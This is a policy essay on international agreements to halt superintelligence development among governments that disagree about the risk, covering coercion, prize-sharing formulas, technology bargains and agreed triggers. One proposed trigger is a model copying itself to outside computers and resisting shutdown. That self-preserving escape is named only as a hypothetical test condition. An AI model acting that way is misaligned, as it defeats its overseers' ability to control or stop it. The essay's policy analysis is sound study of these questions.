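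The 12-month withdrawal process could help when a government's doubts about the danger might not last. A departing member must give up its large chip clusters, so it couldn't use the notice period to get ahead. Its partners would have a year to present new evidence or wait for an election. But a government in a hurry could ignore the procedure and openly break the agreement.

Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have had mixed results. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite severe sanctions. Other countries repeatedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the treaty. The world has so far lived with these failures, but Scher and colleagues argue that even one such failure would be too dangerous with superintelligence.

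### Could coercion start a war?

Under MIRI's proposal, the coalition would impose sanctions on a state moving towards superintelligence, then launch cyberattacks, and then seize or disable its hardware. In extreme cases, the coalition could destroy the hardware. A state that sincerely believed its project was safe might see all this as unprovoked aggression by rivals who wanted to keep it weak.

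Suppose the coalition puts the chance that the project kills everyone at 10%, and the chance that bombing the data centres starts a war that kills a tenth of humanity at 20%. By these estimates, attacking would kill 2% of humanity on average and waiting would kill 10%, so the coalition attacks. The sceptic sees no danger in its own project, so it thinks an attack would carry the same risk of war for no benefit. It decides that nobody would be so reckless and ignores the threat. Their disagreement about AI could therefore lead to war even though both sides agree about how terrible the war would be.

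Scher and colleagues increase this risk by treating the creation of a superintelligence outside the agreement as comparable to a large nuclear exchange. A government that accepted the comparison could justify almost any countermeasure. If the sceptic had nuclear weapons, trying to stop it might lead to nuclear war. The coalition could lower the danger by announcing in advance exactly what it would attack and by offering the sceptic inspections that could clear it of suspicion. But if the sceptic carried on openly, the coalition would still have to choose between fighting and giving way.

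Trade pressure would probably be enough to coerce a small state with few chips, but coercion is a poor substitute for persuasion when the state is large. Any coalition would have to weigh its confidence in its own view of AI against the much better understood danger of war between nuclear powers.

### Sharing the prize

States that race because they are afraid to lose might stop if losing were less costly. Tan discusses a "windfall clause", under which the first to deploy an aligned AGI would owe its rivals part of the gains. He calculates the share *S* that would make states wait until deploying AGI was worthwhile for both of them together:

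*S* = (1 − *p*) × *D* / (*I* + 2 × (1 − *p*) × *D*)

If *I* is 1, *p* is 80% and *D* is 10, the share is 2 / 5, or 40%. A state would then prefer going first to coming second only once AGI was worth 6.25, five times the 1.25 needed when the winner took everything.

The clause also works on a state that disagrees about the danger. *D* cancels out of the choice between leading and following, so a state that thinks catastrophe would be mild waits just as long as one that thinks it would be severe. With the same 40% share, a state that saw no risk of misalignment would wait until AGI was worth 5.

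These results apply to a race in which someone is sure to deploy. While a halt is working, a state that doubts the danger compares deploying with a world where nobody does. If it sees no risk and can keep 60% of the prize, it will deploy once AGI is worth 1.67. Prize-sharing can therefore reassure a state that mistrusts its rival, but it does little to restrain one that thinks the world is giving up an enormous benefit for nothing.

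The winner may also refuse to pay. If superintelligence brings the military dominance that Tan assumes, nobody could make the winner pay. States could guard against this by placing assets with a neutral custodian beforehand, but those assets would be worth far less than what the winner gains. Rivals may also be unable to share some of those gains, such as military security.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

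A leader could instead offer technology as compensation before the race ends. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models an agreement in which a lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power for peaceful purposes. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for a promise of help with civilian technology.

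A leader would find it hard to buy the same restraint with money. After years of payments, the laggard might be too far behind to threaten to race, and the leader could stop paying. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats. Stafford and Trager find that this threat can make the deal self-enforcing, even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

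When the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. A laggard just behind the leader would rather race because it has a good chance of winning, while a leader far in front has little to fear from the laggard and so no reason to share.

A lagging country that doubted the danger could accept this bargain because the technology would be useful to it. The bargain would suit a government that mainly resents being left behind, as many poorer countries do, but it would fail with one that values superintelligence above anything the leader would share.

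Applying Stafford and Trager's bargain to a halt raises two further problems. First, only the laggard has to give anything up in their bargain, while a halt also binds the leader, which would make fewer new discoveries and might eventually run out of things to share. The leader could release its existing methods in instalments, or share medical and industrial systems that the halt still allowed. Second, knowledge useful for permitted systems may also help the laggard build forbidden ones.

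Whether a narrower gap is dangerous depends partly on how hostile the two states are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a related model, in which states choose between deploying a risky technology at once and first learning to make it safer. In this model, a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use the technology unless it catches up with the leader, so helping it to catch up could increase the danger. A highly hostile laggard that is already close behind deploys the technology while it is still unsafe to try to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. States may also respond to safer technology by taking more risks with it, which is a reason for caution about sharing safety methods.

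### Triggers agreed in advance

Governments that disagree about what AI will do could agree now on what would change their policy. For example, they could promise to halt if independent testers found that a model could copy itself to outside computers and resist attempts to shut it down.

Disagreement can make such a promise easier to obtain. Suppose two governments would each lose 10 units from a halt. One thinks there is a 40% chance that the triggering event will happen within three years, and the other thinks the chance is 2%. The sceptical government's expected loss from making the promise is only 0.2, so it might agree in exchange for a trade concession worth 0.5 and expect to gain. For that small concession, the worried government would get what it believes is a 40% chance of a halt.

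When the event happens, the sceptic's expected cost jumps from 0.2 to 10, which gives it a strong reason to argue that the test was flawed or the incident didn't count. The parties could reduce this temptation by naming a neutral tester, specifying a precise measurement, and putting something valuable at stake beforehand. Under Tan's liability scheme, developers who deploy AGI without a safety certificate forfeit their deposits even if it does no harm, because nobody would be left to pay a penalty that fell due only after human extinction.

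Scher and colleagues include a limited automatic response in their draft treaty. If delay would be dangerous, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately tighten the limits on training, chip clusters and research. The new limits would lapse after 30 days unless every member of the Executive Council approved them. A sceptical United States or China could therefore end the response after a month, though that might be long enough to examine the evidence.

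The draft could also come into force in stages, starting with trust-building measures and openness about AI projects. A sceptical country might agree to declare its chips now and to halt only if the trigger fired. Inspectors would then already know where the chips were, which would make a broken promise easier to detect.

Triggers work best when the disagreement is about timing or about whether a particular danger will ever appear. They are useless if the danger arrives without warning. A trigger based on a dangerous ability may also fire too late, because someone must already have built a system that has it. Scher and colleagues warn that governments would then have to control everyone who could run the system, as well as everyone who could train another. A trigger based on a less dangerous ability would leave more time, but the sceptic would be less sure that it would never fire, and so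 would ask for more in return.

### Supporting a halt for other reasons

Finally, a government may want a halt without worrying about misalignment. Scher and colleagues expect some support from people who fear mass unemployment, the misuse of AI, or weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence. They also warn that an aligned superintelligence could give unrivalled power to whoever controlled it, possibly as few as one to ten people. A government could fear that outcome more if it thought alignment was easy, because the superintelligence would then do exactly what its owners wanted.

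China's leaders may be open to this kind of argument, since their minister of state security is concerned about AI as a threat to the political regime. A Chinese official who thought misalignment far-fetched could still welcome an agreement that stopped an American company from gaining overwhelming power.

Other worries can add to a mild fear of catastrophe. The doubter who saw a 3% risk of a catastrophe 1.5 times as bad as winning is good would gain 13% by racing alone. If it also expected a hurried victory to bring unemployment and unrest that would take away about a fifth of the prize's value, it would keep the halt without having to change its mind about misalignment.

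The agreement would have to leave room for members' different reasons for signing. Negotiators could drop the warning of human extinction from the preamble to Scher and colleagues' draft agreement without weakening the limits or inspections, which bind a member whatever its reasons.

But governments with different worries may want different rules. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would let people keep using today's AI, so it would do little for a government worried about the jobs that AI is already replacing. That government might prefer limits on how companies use AI, but those limits would not stop anyone from training a superintelligence in secret. A government that feared concentrated power might accept superintelligence if several countries controlled it together. Another might fear for its own political system and want an exemption for its own laboratories.

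Countries' reasons for joining could also stop applying at different times. A government that joined to protect jobs might leave once it had found a way to share out the wealth from automation, even if nobody had yet solved alignment. A country that joined because it was behind in AI might lose interest if it caught up. The remaining members would then have to persuade such a country that misalignment was dangerous, or make leaving worse for it than staying.
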